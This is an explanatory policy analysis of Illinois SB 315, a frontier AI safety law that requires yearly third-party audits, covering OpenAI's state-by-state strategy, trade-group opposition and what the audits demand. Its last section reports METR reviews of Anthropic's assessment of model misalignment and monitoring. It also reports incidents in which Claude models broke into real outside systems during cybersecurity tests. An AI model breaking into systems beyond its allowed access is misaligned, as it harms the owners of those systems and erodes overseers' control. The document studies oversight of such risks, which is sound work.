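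Making a voluntary practice compulsory also changes something, even for a company that already follows it. Before, a developer could stop publishing its framework and face nothing worse than bad press. It could also decline to start, and Fernandez's baseline was for "every leading AI developer", including those that had done less than Anthropic. (WAND's paraphrase leaves out the word "leading", which makes the law sound much broader than it is.)

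California's earlier law weakens this second defense. It took effect on January 1, 2026, so by May the largest developers were not publishing their frameworks purely by choice. For the three practices on Fernandez's list, Illinois mostly added another attorney general who could sue. The claim that Illinois set a new standard therefore depends almost entirely on the audit.

Under this standard, each company still decides how much danger it will accept. Two developers could both pass their audits in 2028 even if only one of their frameworks would have allowed the public release of a model like Mythos.

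## Why OpenAI supported the law

OpenAI backed SB 315 mainly because most of it copied laws that California and New York already had. The company wants Congress to set one national standard for frontier models and, until then, wants the large states to pass matching laws. That plan works best when states add little of their own, whereas Anthropic hoped each state would add to what the last one required. OpenAI supported the bill even though Illinois added a yearly audit.

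### What OpenAI said in May

*Intelligence as a Utility*, the May 13 issue of OpenAI's policy newsletter The Prompt, was the first issue to endorse legislation. It backed SB 315 and the federal Kids Online Safety Act. OpenAI said it supported SB 315 because the bill took a "risk-based approach", aimed at the most powerful models and the gravest harms, and because it advanced a national framework that California and New York had started. The issue mentioned the bill's audits but did not give them as a reason for supporting it.

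Ann O'Leary made much the same case that day, telling Capitol News Illinois that OpenAI would prefer national standards, but that without federal action the three states were "helping to create a de facto nationwide approach", as Moore quotes her. Within a week Lehane used a stronger phrase, a de facto "national standard".

OpenAI repeated the argument in its committee testimony. According to Schweikert, the company said that rules aimed at the most capable models and the worst harms would protect consumers and still leave smaller companies room to grow. The Act does work this way, since it places no duties on a firm that only builds on someone else's model.

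When the House passed the bill on May 27, Lehane praised the legislature's "real bipartisan leadership" in a statement to WIRED. He said more capable AI made it important to have "clear expectations" on matters such as transparency and incident reporting. Neither he nor O'Leary mentioned the audits in the remarks the two outlets quoted. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez began his comments that same day with the audits.

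OpenAI also published a Frontier Governance Framework on May 27, a voluntary document written to fit the requirements of all three states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's guide to the Act, treats the framework as a sign that the industry may be moving toward the states' standard. At the least, OpenAI was planning for the three laws together more than a month before Pritzker signed the Illinois one.

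### How reverse federalism is supposed to work

Lehane calls the strategy "reverse federalism". States write the rule first, and Congress then adopts it as the national rule instead of setting one itself, as it normally would.

The plan began as a fallback. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to preempt state AI laws, which it said risked "bogging down innovation". More than 781 AI bills were then pending in state legislatures, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). But Congress did not pass a federal AI law. In the interview Politico published on May 20, 2026, Lehane said it would be great to "wave a magic wand" and have one, but that California, New York and Illinois were not waiting for Washington.

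His next premise was that these states would regulate AI no matter what the industry did. They were "deep blue" (reliably Democratic) and tended to favor regulation, so the open question was "what kind" of rules they would adopt. If Lehane was right, a company that fought every bill would usually lose and have little say over the laws that passed.

In 2024, a determined opponent could still stop an AI safety bill. That year, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a stricter one, partly at the urging of OpenAI's lobbyists. By the time SB 315 came up in 2026, California and New York had both passed laws, and no one in the Illinois House voted against the bill.

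Given that the states will act, OpenAI wants them to "come together and mirror each other", in Lehane's words. A developer would then have one set of duties, enforced by several states. Lehane spoke of needing a "critical mass" of states, and a few large ones may be enough. The California, New York and Illinois laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the developer is based, according to Crowell & Moring. To escape them, a company would have to withdraw its products from all three states, which no large developer could afford.

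This part of the plan has largely worked. Crowell & Moring advises developers to build a single compliance program for all three states, designed around the strictest deadlines. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, a newsletter on state legislation, also describes the definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical, except for the audit.

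Lehane told Politico that governors were "incredibly important" in keeping state laws alike, because a legislature may pass many bills but the governor makes the final decision. He thought Newsom and Governor Kathy Hochul of New York were particularly sensitive to the risk of losing AI business through an overly strict law. Newsom's spokesperson replied that no single stakeholder engineered the governor's decisions on AI. In Illinois, the negotiators settled the text in the legislature, and Pritzker promised to sign it on the day it passed.

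The last step is for Congress to adopt the states' standard. OpenAI would then like federal law to displace state laws on the same risks, as it told Congress in June in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The company therefore still wants what it asked for in March 2025, but now seeks it through the states. Lehane told Politico that the states would in effect create "the standards that we originally called for at the federal level".

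He expects state laws to make a federal one easier, since Congress could build on rules that large states have already tried. But Shakeel Hashim argues in Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that each stronger state law increases the concessions needed for a federal deal. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, was offering mandatory transparency rules in return for a moratorium on state AI laws. Hashim thought safety campaigners would no longer accept that trade once Illinois had passed an audit requirement. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, which backed the bill, told him that advocates "have a stronger hand to play when stronger laws are on the books".

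A tested state law could give Congress a model to copy, but a stricter one could also give members who dislike regulation more to object to. OpenAI says it wants audits in the federal law too, so on its stated position it should not mind accepting them in exchange for preemption. The trade-off would matter if Congress offered preemption without audits and OpenAI had to decide whether to support it.

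### The comparison with data privacy

Lehane told Politico that he had modeled the plan on the technology industry's success with data privacy. Congress never passed a general privacy law, so the industry's lobbyists went from state to state and secured nearly identical laws in many of them.

The privacy precedent supports the part of the plan in which states copy each other, but Congress never passed a comprehensive federal privacy law. If AI regulation goes the same way, the matching state laws will be permanent, and the details that OpenAI treats as provisional will matter much more.

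Privacy advocates widely considered those state laws too favorable to the industry, mainly because people could not sue companies that broke them. The Illinois Act has the same gap, since only the attorney general can seek its main penalties.

The gap probably does less harm here than under the privacy statute, without which someone whose data a company has misused often has no good claim. The family of someone killed in a disaster that an AI model helped cause can still sue for negligence, because SB 315 does not affect ordinary claims. The liability shield in SB 3444, which OpenAI disowned in May, would have blocked most of those claims. But a family cannot sue merely because a developer skipped its audit or ignored its own framework, since only the attorney general can go to court under the Act over those failures.

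Lehane replied to the comparison by saying that OpenAI is asking states for relatively strong safety rules this time, which could help slow or reverse the public's growing opposition to AI. He said the company believed government had "a really important role to play", and that seeing it play that role would give people confidence in the technology.

Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026) reports an interview from May 12, the day before the endorsement, in which Lehane worried about the consequences of AI becoming unpopular. He warned that bad politics could crush the AI companies if they did not find ways to share the wealth they create. The interview was about money and the organization of government, so it is only indirect evidence about SB 315. It does show that Lehane saw public distrust as a threat to the business, and a law that many people regard as a gift to the industry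 would do little to reduce that distrust.

Critics doubt that the rules are as strong as Lehane suggests. In *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group hostile to Lehane, describes reverse federalism as support for "permissive AI policies in the largest states". By the group's count, OpenAI reported spending more than $300,000 on lobbying in California for the 2025–26 session and nearly $140,000 in New York in 2025. In Illinois, the company had hired a lobbying firm, Zephyr Government Strategies, but had not yet reported any spending.

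Politico's own assessment was similar but milder. It said the laws OpenAI favors are generally more permissive than safety advocates would like. That is true of SB 315, which sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. But SB 315 is less permissive than the other two laws because it lets an outsider check what the company says about itself.

### Three essential elements

Lehane gave the fullest account of the plan on July 15, nine days after Pritzker signed the bill, in an essay on OpenAI's website. Critical decisions about AI, and about frontier safety first of all, should be made "by democratic governments, not solely by frontier labs", argues Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He names three elements that state laws should share:

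- a documented safety framework, with risk assessments of frontier models and public disclosure of the results;
- reporting of serious safety incidents;
- independent, objective audits.

He said that California established the disclosure rules, that New York showed a second state could adopt them, and that Illinois "complemented" them by requiring independent verification of key disclosures.

Lehane accepts that legislators often have to add other provisions to win votes. But he calls these three elements essential and warns that, without discipline, states will drift into "policy creep". He argues that this would create a patchwork of laws that regulators struggle to enforce and consumers find confusing, and would use up resources that developers, "especially at start-ups and small companies", could better spend on safety.

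The concern about start-ups is weak for laws like SB 315, which put the expensive duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The point about resources is more persuasive for the large developers. Suppose five states each want a slightly different risk report on the same model. Five reports on the same tests would make nobody safer than one would, and writing them would often take time away from the people who test the model, because the writers need to understand its dangers.

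Lehane's list of three elements that states should share omits whistleblower protections, which California and Illinois both provide, but includes audits, which only Illinois requires. He introduces the list with "broadly speaking" and later includes whistleblower protections among the requirements for a federal law, so the omission is probably loose summary and not opposition. Still, a legislator could follow the whole list and leave whistleblowers unprotected.

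### Where OpenAI wants the states to stop

Lehane also warns against "mission creep". He thinks states should not manage significant national security risks, make what amount to national security decisions for the whole country, or carry out highly technical reviews of models. He wants federal experts to do that work because they have the resources, access to classified systems and capacity to work closely with the companies' own teams.

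There is a good argument for this. In a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the model might give a long, confident answer about growing a pathogen. The answer is dangerous if it would help someone through the steps where people usually fail, and some of what governments know about those steps is secret. A state official without a security clearance might mistake the answer for a harmless textbook summary when a federal weapons expert would recognize the crucial information in it. The official might also be alarmed by something that any biology student knows.

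If Illinois could block a release, a mistaken decision might also delay the model everywhere, including for people who need it for defense. Lehane emphasizes this risk. He wants the most capable models to reach government, allies and the operators of critical infrastructure quickly, so that they can find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do.

The weak point in Lehane's argument is that the federal system that would do the technical reviews did not fully exist when he wrote. He acknowledges that the government was testing models before it had finished its testing framework, which dealt with cyberattacks and which the administration hoped to have in place by early August. He still wanted Congress to give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a broader role. If states had followed his advice in July 2026, they would have left the technical reviews to a federal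 process that no statute yet required.

Lehane objects to states conducting technical reviews of models themselves. He does not say in the essay whether he would also object to a state requiring developers to hire a qualified private firm to do the review.

In September OpenAI partly answered this. Lehane wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would keep supporting state legislation until Congress acts, and he announced support for four California bills. One deals with the infrastructure for independent safety assessments and another with standards for AI auditors. So OpenAI accepts that states may help organize private assessors, which goes somewhat beyond the three elements in Lehane's July list.

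The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* notes that OpenAI had said nothing about a harsher proposal in Florida, where the attorney general wanted the power to suspend AI companies' operations. The article concludes that OpenAI's principle is "which state rules, not whether". Lehane would probably agree, since he told Politico in May that the question was what kind of regulation there would be.

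### Why the audit was a problem for the plan

If the aim was three matching laws, the audit requirement was the one large provision that did not match. According to Transformer, the original version of New York's bill also required audits, but industry opposition led to their removal.

Jeremy Kudon raised the problem in committee. He runs the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies that opposed the bill. Kudon said the audit "kind of violates the principle that we set out at the very beginning", which was to have three states "all following the same framework" in the first year of such laws. Schweikert reports that other opponents shared this concern. They wanted the audit removed for the same reason that OpenAI supported the bill.

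Kudon was right about the wording of the laws. Lehane's essay obscures the difference between them by asking states to "continue aligning" on the three elements "as California, New York, and Illinois have". The three states have aligned on safety frameworks and incident reports, but only Illinois requires audits.

OpenAI's best argument, reflected in the word "complemented", is that the Illinois audit builds on a common standard. The auditor checks a safety framework that California and New York already require in much the same form, so the audit makes compliance more expensive without requiring a different framework for each state.

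The audit also fits within Lehane's limits on the states. Akerman, a law firm, notes that SB 315 relies on the expertise of private third parties rather than that of the state, "which may be lacking". Levi and colleagues explain that the auditor compares what the company did with what it promised and assesses the internal controls meant to keep it compliant. Illinois never has to decide whether a model could help someone build a weapon. This arrangement is close to ideal for a company that wants outside checks but does not want fifty state testing agencies.

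Ninia Linero of the trade group TechNet raised an objection that is harder to answer, telling the committee on May 20 that private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without "established national standards, certifications, or clear regulatory guardrails". Without agreed standards, audits could be unfair and could also differ between states. A second state could copy the Illinois text word for word, but its auditors might read more documents or accept weaker evidence, which would produce the patchwork that OpenAI wants to avoid.

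OpenAI seems to have recognized the need for common auditing standards. Transformer reports that the company called for CAISI to develop them in the week of the endorsement, and in its June proposal to Congress, OpenAI asked for common standards that would let audits work across jurisdictions. The Illinois law passed before any such standards existed, but its audits do not start until 2028, which leaves time to write them.

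A company that cared only about uniformity would have pushed to drop the audit, and Nathan Calvin of Encode had expected OpenAI to do so. He was pleasantly surprised by the endorsement, though he also told Politico that there was "some kind of complexity here that is genuinely tricky". His surprise is meaningful because he is inclined to be skeptical of OpenAI, which subpoenaed him in 2025 over his work on California's safety law.

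OpenAI has not explained in detail why it accepted the audit. Lehane's remarks about public confidence suggest one reason, which is that people who distrust AI companies have more cause to believe an outside auditor than a company's own report. Another possible reason is that an attempt to remove the audit might well have failed. Anthropic had already testified for a House bill that included audits, and a Senate committee approved SB 315 with no votes against it in the week OpenAI endorsed it. Such an attempt would also have come only weeks after the criticism over SB 3444.

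In May, OpenAI mentioned audits in passing. By July, Lehane was calling them essential. This change suggests that OpenAI first accepted audits as part of a bill it wanted for other reasons, and later came to treat them as part of the national standard. If audits are essential to that standard, California and New York would have to amend their laws to meet it, even though Lehane credits them with starting it.

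## The industry groups that opposed the law

OpenAI and Anthropic broke with most of the technology lobby when they endorsed SB 315. TechNet, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), Chamber of Progress and the American Innovators Network all opposed the bill, and the Consumer Technology Association urged legislators to slow down. The groups objected mainly to the audit clause. NetChoice told Governor Pritzker that if he saw merit in the rest of the bill, he could strike only that clause and send the bill back to the legislature.

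### Whether anyone could do the audits

Schweikert reports that John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, told a committee on May 13 he saw nothing that would "prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor". The sponsors responded with a May 19 rewrite that required auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in frontier model safety, and barred financial ties between auditor and developer.

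Curran became a chief co-sponsor on May 27, according to LegiScan, and called the bill "a bold first step" in a statement in Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). After the signing, the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) approvingly mentioned the rules on auditors' expertise and conflicts of interest.

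After the rewrite, TechNet's Ninia Linero still objected that auditors' judgments would be subjective without national standards. The wording of the law partly supports her. An auditor must decide whether a developer has "substantially complied", which deviations are "material", and how good the company's internal controls are. If a developer promises "appropriate" safeguards before release in its framework, one auditor might accept a signed memo as evidence that they are in place, while another might ask for proof that they work. Financial auditors make similar judgments, but they are licensed and can draw on decades of shared practice.

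NetChoice, which campaigns for free enterprise online, made the most detailed case against the bill. In the group's May 26 testimony, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) pointed out that the bill requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" although none exist for frontier model safety. She anticipated the reply that the market would catch up, but objected that the bill created no pathway or timeline for developing the standards and the auditors.

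She also objected to two provisions that are not in the enacted law, a ban on releasing models that pose "unreasonable" catastrophic risk and a provision on children's emotional distress. Bos (2026) left both out when she wrote to Pritzker a week later under the same title. But she was right that the law never defines "meaningful" human oversight. It is unclear, for example, whether a cyberattack by an AI agent would count as a catastrophic risk if a person glanced at the agent's work once an hour.

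CCIA, whose members are communications and technology firms, wanted Illinois to study independent verification before requiring it. Its *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) asked the state to find out whether credible auditors exist, what standards they would apply, how the state would keep them consistent, and whether they need licenses. It cited Virginia, which had ordered a feasibility study instead of requiring verification.

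Scott Wisor of Secure AI replied that suitable firms already exist. He told The Center Square that they include small AI evaluation specialists and traditional auditors such as Deloitte and KPMG. He also named the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of research organizations that includes METR and Transluce, in comments to WIRED. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network countered that no company in the country is accredited to audit frontier models. Both claims can be true, since a firm may be able to audit these models even if nobody yet issues a credential for doing so.

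How much the missing standards matter depends on what the auditor has to check. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls the opponents' argument weak, partly because checking a company against its own framework does not require settled science on how dangerous AI models are. The center also expects the law to help auditing expertise grow faster. That is plausible, because firms have little reason to build an auditing practice before anyone has to buy audits. A 2026 study might have found too few auditors for that reason.

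The center also replies that the 2028 start leaves enough time to prepare. But the Act does not require any agency to accredit auditors or write standards for them, and it does not let the state postpone the audits if standards are late. An earlier bill, SB 3261, might have dealt with this. The Illinois General Assembly's synopsis of that bill lists both third-party audits and rulemaking by the attorney general, who might have used that power to say what an audit must include.

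Bos's point about the missing pathway is therefore the strongest objection, though she exaggerates its consequences. She says developers face an "impossible choice" between hiring auditors who do not exist and risking penalties of up to $3 million. That maximum applies only to repeat violations, and a developer that hired a reputable firm in good faith would be an unlikely target. Shallow or inconsistent audits are a more realistic danger than developers being unable to comply.

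### Whether audits would expose secrets

Chamber of Progress, a trade group that lists Google, Apple, Amazon and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as partners, wrote to legislators on the morning of the House vote. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, told WIRED that the bill "would force companies to expose sensitive systems to untested auditors".

Audits create a security risk because an auditor may need to read unredacted test results on biological weapons, or a description of how a company protects its model weights. A thief who cannot steal this information from the developer might try the auditor instead.

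The May 19 rewrite had already given developers ways to reduce this risk. Developers choose the auditor and can require it to work on their premises, copy nothing and take no notes. The Act also exempts auditors' working papers from public records requests if the state obtains them. These protections let developers control most of the risk, but they weaken the audit somewhat, because a long technical record is harder to check without taking notes.

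Kovacevich also called the law "all liability and no standards". The complaint about standards is fair, for the reasons Bos gave, but the one about liability isn't, since the law gives victims no new right to sue and its fines are small for companies of this size.

### Whether the law would burden start-ups

The American Innovators Network represents what it calls "Little Tech". When it launched, it named Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator and three technology companies as partners. By April 2026, when it appointed Kudon as executive director, it had added two dozen more organizations, according to the American Innovators Network (2026). Andreessen Horowitz is also a partner of the trade group that has Google and Apple as partners. The network's disagreement with Illinois went beyond audits, because it had also called for a temporary halt to state AI regulation in general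 in *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation*.

Kudon told the Senate committee that audits were an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few or no lawyers. But start-ups will not need an audit unless their revenue crosses the $500 million threshold. The law counts affiliates' revenue toward this threshold, but it defines an affiliate by control, so a minority investment from a rich venture capital firm would not normally push a start-up over it.

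He also argued that the threshold would catch more companies over time, since $500 million is "actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry. He is probably right about the trend, because the Act does not adjust the figure for inflation or industry growth. But this is a weak reason to oppose the audit, because a company that has trained a frontier model and takes in $500 million a year can afford an auditor. If the threshold becomes a problem, the state agency can use its yearly reports to recommend changes.

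Kudon's worry about open models is harder to dismiss. A company with twelve employees might download an openly available frontier model and fine-tune it to review contracts. The Act counts the computing used in the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, so the modified model could qualify as a frontier model and the company as a frontier developer. But the definition of a developer suggests the company would not qualify, because it covers someone who trains a model "using computing power that meets" the threshold, and the company's own computing would fall far below that.

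The last amendment in the Illinois General Assembly's records, from May 21, deleted a clause that might have settled who is liable when someone other than the developer modifies a model. The Consumer Technology Association, which represents more than 1,200 companies and runs the CES trade show, complained in a letter the next day that the bill left this unclear (CTA, 2026).

Even on the less favorable reading, the twelve-person company would have only the lighter duties of a small frontier developer and would not need an audit. The objection is still a legitimate complaint about unclear drafting, but the likely burden is small.

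The law might also affect start-ups indirectly. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the start-up advocacy group Engine, warns that rules designed for the largest models still affect the companies that build on them. Engine does not estimate the effect. One audit a year is unlikely to change what a large developer charges its customers, but an audit that delayed a release would affect all of those customers.

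Bos predicted that frontier developers would leave Illinois for states with clearer rules or none. Moving would not exempt them, because the law applies to developers wherever they are based.

CTA also wanted Illinois to wait and see how the California and New York laws worked, and it warned against passing a broad package of AI bills in the last days of the session. The criticism of the rush is fair, because the Senate passed SB 315 ten days after the text appeared and adopted the last amendment on the day Edly-Allen filed it. Audits were not a surprise, though, since SB 3261 had proposed them in February.

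### What Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI said

The other large developers said almost nothing in public. On the day of the House vote, Google, Meta and xAI did not immediately reply to a request for comment from NBC News. Microsoft and the Association for Competitive Technology, a trade group for app developers, do not seem to have taken public positions.

The trade groups' views do not establish the positions of companies that have stayed silent. Both of Bos's documents include a note that NetChoice's views are not necessarily those of its members. Google's partnership with Chamber of Progress shows that Google supports the group, but not that it asked for or approved the letter on SB 315.

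A company's general attitude to state regulation does not reliably predict its position on a particular bill either. In August 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the federal government to stop states from regulating AI. Nine months later, OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. Google and Meta may have opposed it privately or decided that they could accept it.

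### What difference the endorsements made

New York, which dropped its audit requirement, is the closest comparison. Route Fifty's *'Little tech' lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025) describes a memo from the American Innovators Network, one of the groups that fought the New York bill, telling legislators that this and other AI bills went "far beyond targeted oversight". The NYU center says New York dropped the audits because of strong industry influence, while Illinois did not give in to a fierce lobby that OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined.

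The comparison suggests that the endorsements helped, but the two states differed in other ways. Illinois acted later, when two large states already had frontier AI laws and Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos. The governors also behaved differently. On the day SB 315 passed, Pritzker promised to sign it, before NetChoice and CCIA had asked him to veto it. If he had struck out the audit, the legislature could have overridden him with a three-fifths vote in each chamber, and both chambers had passed the bill with much more support than that.

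The endorsements probably did not decide whether Illinois passed a frontier AI law. Democrats controlled both chambers and passed other technology bills without a consensus. Governing reports that a bill against rent-fixing software passed the Senate 34-21. The Senate's 52-5 vote for SB 315 was not unusually lopsided either, because near-unanimous votes were common that session. Bills on ticket-buying bots and on chatbot users at risk of suicide both passed the Senate 57-0.

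Republican support made the bill's passage even more secure. Rezin and Curran backed it in the Senate, and the House Republican leader, Tony McCombie, became a chief co-sponsor on the day of the final vote. The companies' support may have made it easier for members who worry about burdening business to back the bill, though Curran may have changed his position because the sponsors had fixed the problem he raised. Public opinion also helped. WIRED notes that polls show voters want more regulation of AI, but this was not unique to Illinois and does little to explain why New York dropped its audits.

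SB 3261 already included the audit, but the endorsements probably helped keep it in SB 315. The opponents' central claim was that no company could comply, yet two of the companies that would have to comply were asking legislators to pass the bill. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, made this argument to The Center Square, saying the companies' support showed they were able and willing to work under the proposal. A trade group has trouble rebutting that argument on behalf of developers who disagree with the group.

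Secure AI's advocacy also helped shape the amendments, and Wisor could name firms that might do the audits. Without that work, the companies' willingness would have been a weaker answer to the question of who the auditors would be.

Edly-Allen had already dropped the child protection plan because it crossed other people's "red lines". If OpenAI and Anthropic had both made the audit a red line, she might well have dropped that too, as New York did, and Illinois would probably still have passed a law much like the other two.

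## What the audits demand of the companies

Section 10(d) of the Act, the clause that the trade groups wanted removed, requires a compliance audit, in which an outsider checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework and makes the disclosures the law requires. It does not require an independent evaluation, in which an outsider judges how dangerous a model is without relying on the developer's framework. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a note by the law firm Cooley, calls the new duty "independent verification". The term is accurate, but the developer writes most of the promises that the auditor verifies.

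### The clause, step by step

From January 1, 2028, each large frontier developer must "annually retain" an auditor. The Illinois General Assembly set no deadline for finishing the audit and did not specify which months it must cover. The duty to have a framework begins on the same day, so an auditor who started work that January would have almost nothing to check under Illinois law. The first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit beforehand to find problems before they have to publish any.

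The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm with no AI researchers on staff could qualify if it has contracted with outside specialists.

The developer and the audit firm may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and can choose a different one the next year. The ban on financial interests applies to the audit firm but not to its individual auditors, whose conflicts of interest the report only has to disclose. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the ban covers a firm that also sells the developer tax advice or consulting.

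The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The clause does not mention interviews with staff or direct access to models, so an auditor who wants to ask an engineer why a test ended early may need the company's cooperation. If the company refuses, the auditor could record that in the report, which must describe the audit's methods.

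Under the Act, the audit covers only "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10, although Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the Act's obligations in general. Section 10 contains the rules on the framework, transparency reports, summaries of risk from internal use, redactions, and false or misleading statements. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. The auditor can examine incidents only indirectly, because the framework has to describe how the company identifies and responds to them. A federal law can substitute for the Illinois one only if it requires audits of incident reporting, even though the Illinois Act does not require them itself.

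The auditor's report, signed by the lead auditor, must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explain any material deviation and the reason for it. It must also include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have real power. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the Act does not define "internal controls". The rest of the report covers the audit itself, including who took part, what they read and how they handled conflicts of interest.

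Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary, and send the redacted copy to the state emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer decides what to redact, on the same grounds as in its other published documents. It may not redact a finding just because it is embarrassing, but it will often have permitted grounds to redact the most serious findings. If an auditor found that a company kept its model weights on a badly protected server, for example, the company could reasonably redact the details to avoid helping thieves.

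The state would not necessarily see those details either. As DLA Piper notes, no provision gives a state body an explicit right to the unredacted report, and even the copy that officials can request comes "with redactions". The legislature seems to have expected the state to obtain full copies sometimes, since it exempted them from public records requests. The attorney general might get one through a lawsuit, and the report should still exist then, because the developer has to keep it for as long as the model is deployed plus five years.

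A bad finding does not trigger a penalty by itself. The auditor's recommendations do not bind the developer, and the Act sets no deadline for fixing what the auditor found. The attorney general can treat the report as a lead, but would have to sue and prove that the developer violated its framework or another duty that carries a penalty.

### A weak framework that the company follows

Suppose a developer tests whether its model can attack a power company without human help. The test is a simulated attack with ten stages, from entering the network to shutting off the electricity. Under its framework, the developer will run the test five times before release and add safeguards only if the model completes all ten stages. The model completes nine stages in every run, so the developer releases it with no extra safeguards, as the framework allows.

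The auditor reads the logs, confirms that all five runs took place before release, and checks that the official named in the framework approved the decision. The transparency report gives the results correctly. On these facts, the auditor has to write that the developer substantially complied. The Act contains no standard for judging whether the threshold is too high or five runs are too few, and the only recommendations it requires are on how the developer can better ensure compliance.

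An independent evaluator would start with the model. They might run the test fifty times, give the model better tools, or give it a hint at the stage where it kept failing. If the model completed the attack in four of the fifty runs, the evaluator could report that a patient attacker might do the same, regardless of the framework's thresholds.

The auditor could still criticize the company for omitting one of the ten topics the law requires in its framework, or report that the official who approved the release had no real power to delay it. The audit also covers the ban on misleading statements, because that ban is in Section 10. If the company had written that its model "cannot carry out serious cyberattacks", the nine completed stages would make that claim hard to defend. The ban gives auditors their best chance to judge substance, though it exempts statements that were reasonable and made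 in good faith.

A stricter company might have a framework that requires safeguards once a model completes six stages, and a written report from an outside laboratory before release. Its model completes seven stages, so the company adds the safeguards. The laboratory confirms by phone that they work, and the company releases the model two days before the written report arrives. If the auditor considers the early release material, the published findings will include a deviation, and this company will get a worse report than the less strict one even though its model is safer.

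Developers could avoid this problem by promising less. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights warns that several labs already publish commitments too vague to audit, such as a statement that they "may also solicit external expert input". The law discourages this only by requiring a company that weakens its framework to publish and justify the change.

### The reviews the companies already accept

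Both companies already let outsiders examine some of their safety work. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and assesses their risks, does much of this examination. Its reviews of Anthropic in autumn 2026 are the best available evidence of what an outside reviewer can find and how much of it an Illinois auditor would have to report.

The first review covered the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that dealt with misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic argued that the risk was low, claiming among other things that its models were "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" and that the expected harm from known misalignment was low. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked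 only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July 2026, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

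A compliance auditor would not have to reach most of these conclusions. The auditor could confirm that Anthropic had made the assessment its framework called for and summarized it accurately. Judging whether the evidence was good enough to rule out misalignment is an evaluator's job.

On monitoring, however, an Illinois auditor would also see the unredacted material and could ask whether the public version was misleading about how the company manages catastrophic risk. Leaving out examples is not necessarily misleading, and Anthropic could have had good security reasons for it. But the auditor would have to consider whether it was misleading, because that determines whether the company complied with Section 10.

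In November, METR reviewed another part of the same report, on the risk that AI will automate AI research, this time with extensive non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold".

This finding shows why it is hard to separate compliance from evaluation. Frameworks commonly require extra precautions once a model crosses a threshold. To determine whether a company took the precautions it promised, an auditor must know whether the model crossed the threshold, and reasonable experts can disagree about that. The auditor could check only whether the company followed its own procedure for deciding, or could examine the evidence and decide independently. The Illinois text allows either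 reading, and under the narrower one a company could misjudge its own model and still pass the audit.

METR's experience also suggests that the public may learn a redacted audit's main conclusions but little of the most informative evidence behind them. Alongside the November review, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That sounds much like protecting trade secrets, which Illinois also allows.

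Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR could disclose whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted information. The Act does not give auditors this right. It leaves the developer to describe and justify the redactions, so a reader may not know whether the redacted material supports the auditor's conclusion or is only background.

Preparing for outside review can uncover problems before the reviewer reads anything. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found a set that the scan had missed, which revealed a fourth incident. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts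 and found no other case as severe. Preparing for a yearly audit could also uncover problems, since someone has to collect the records and notice what is missing.

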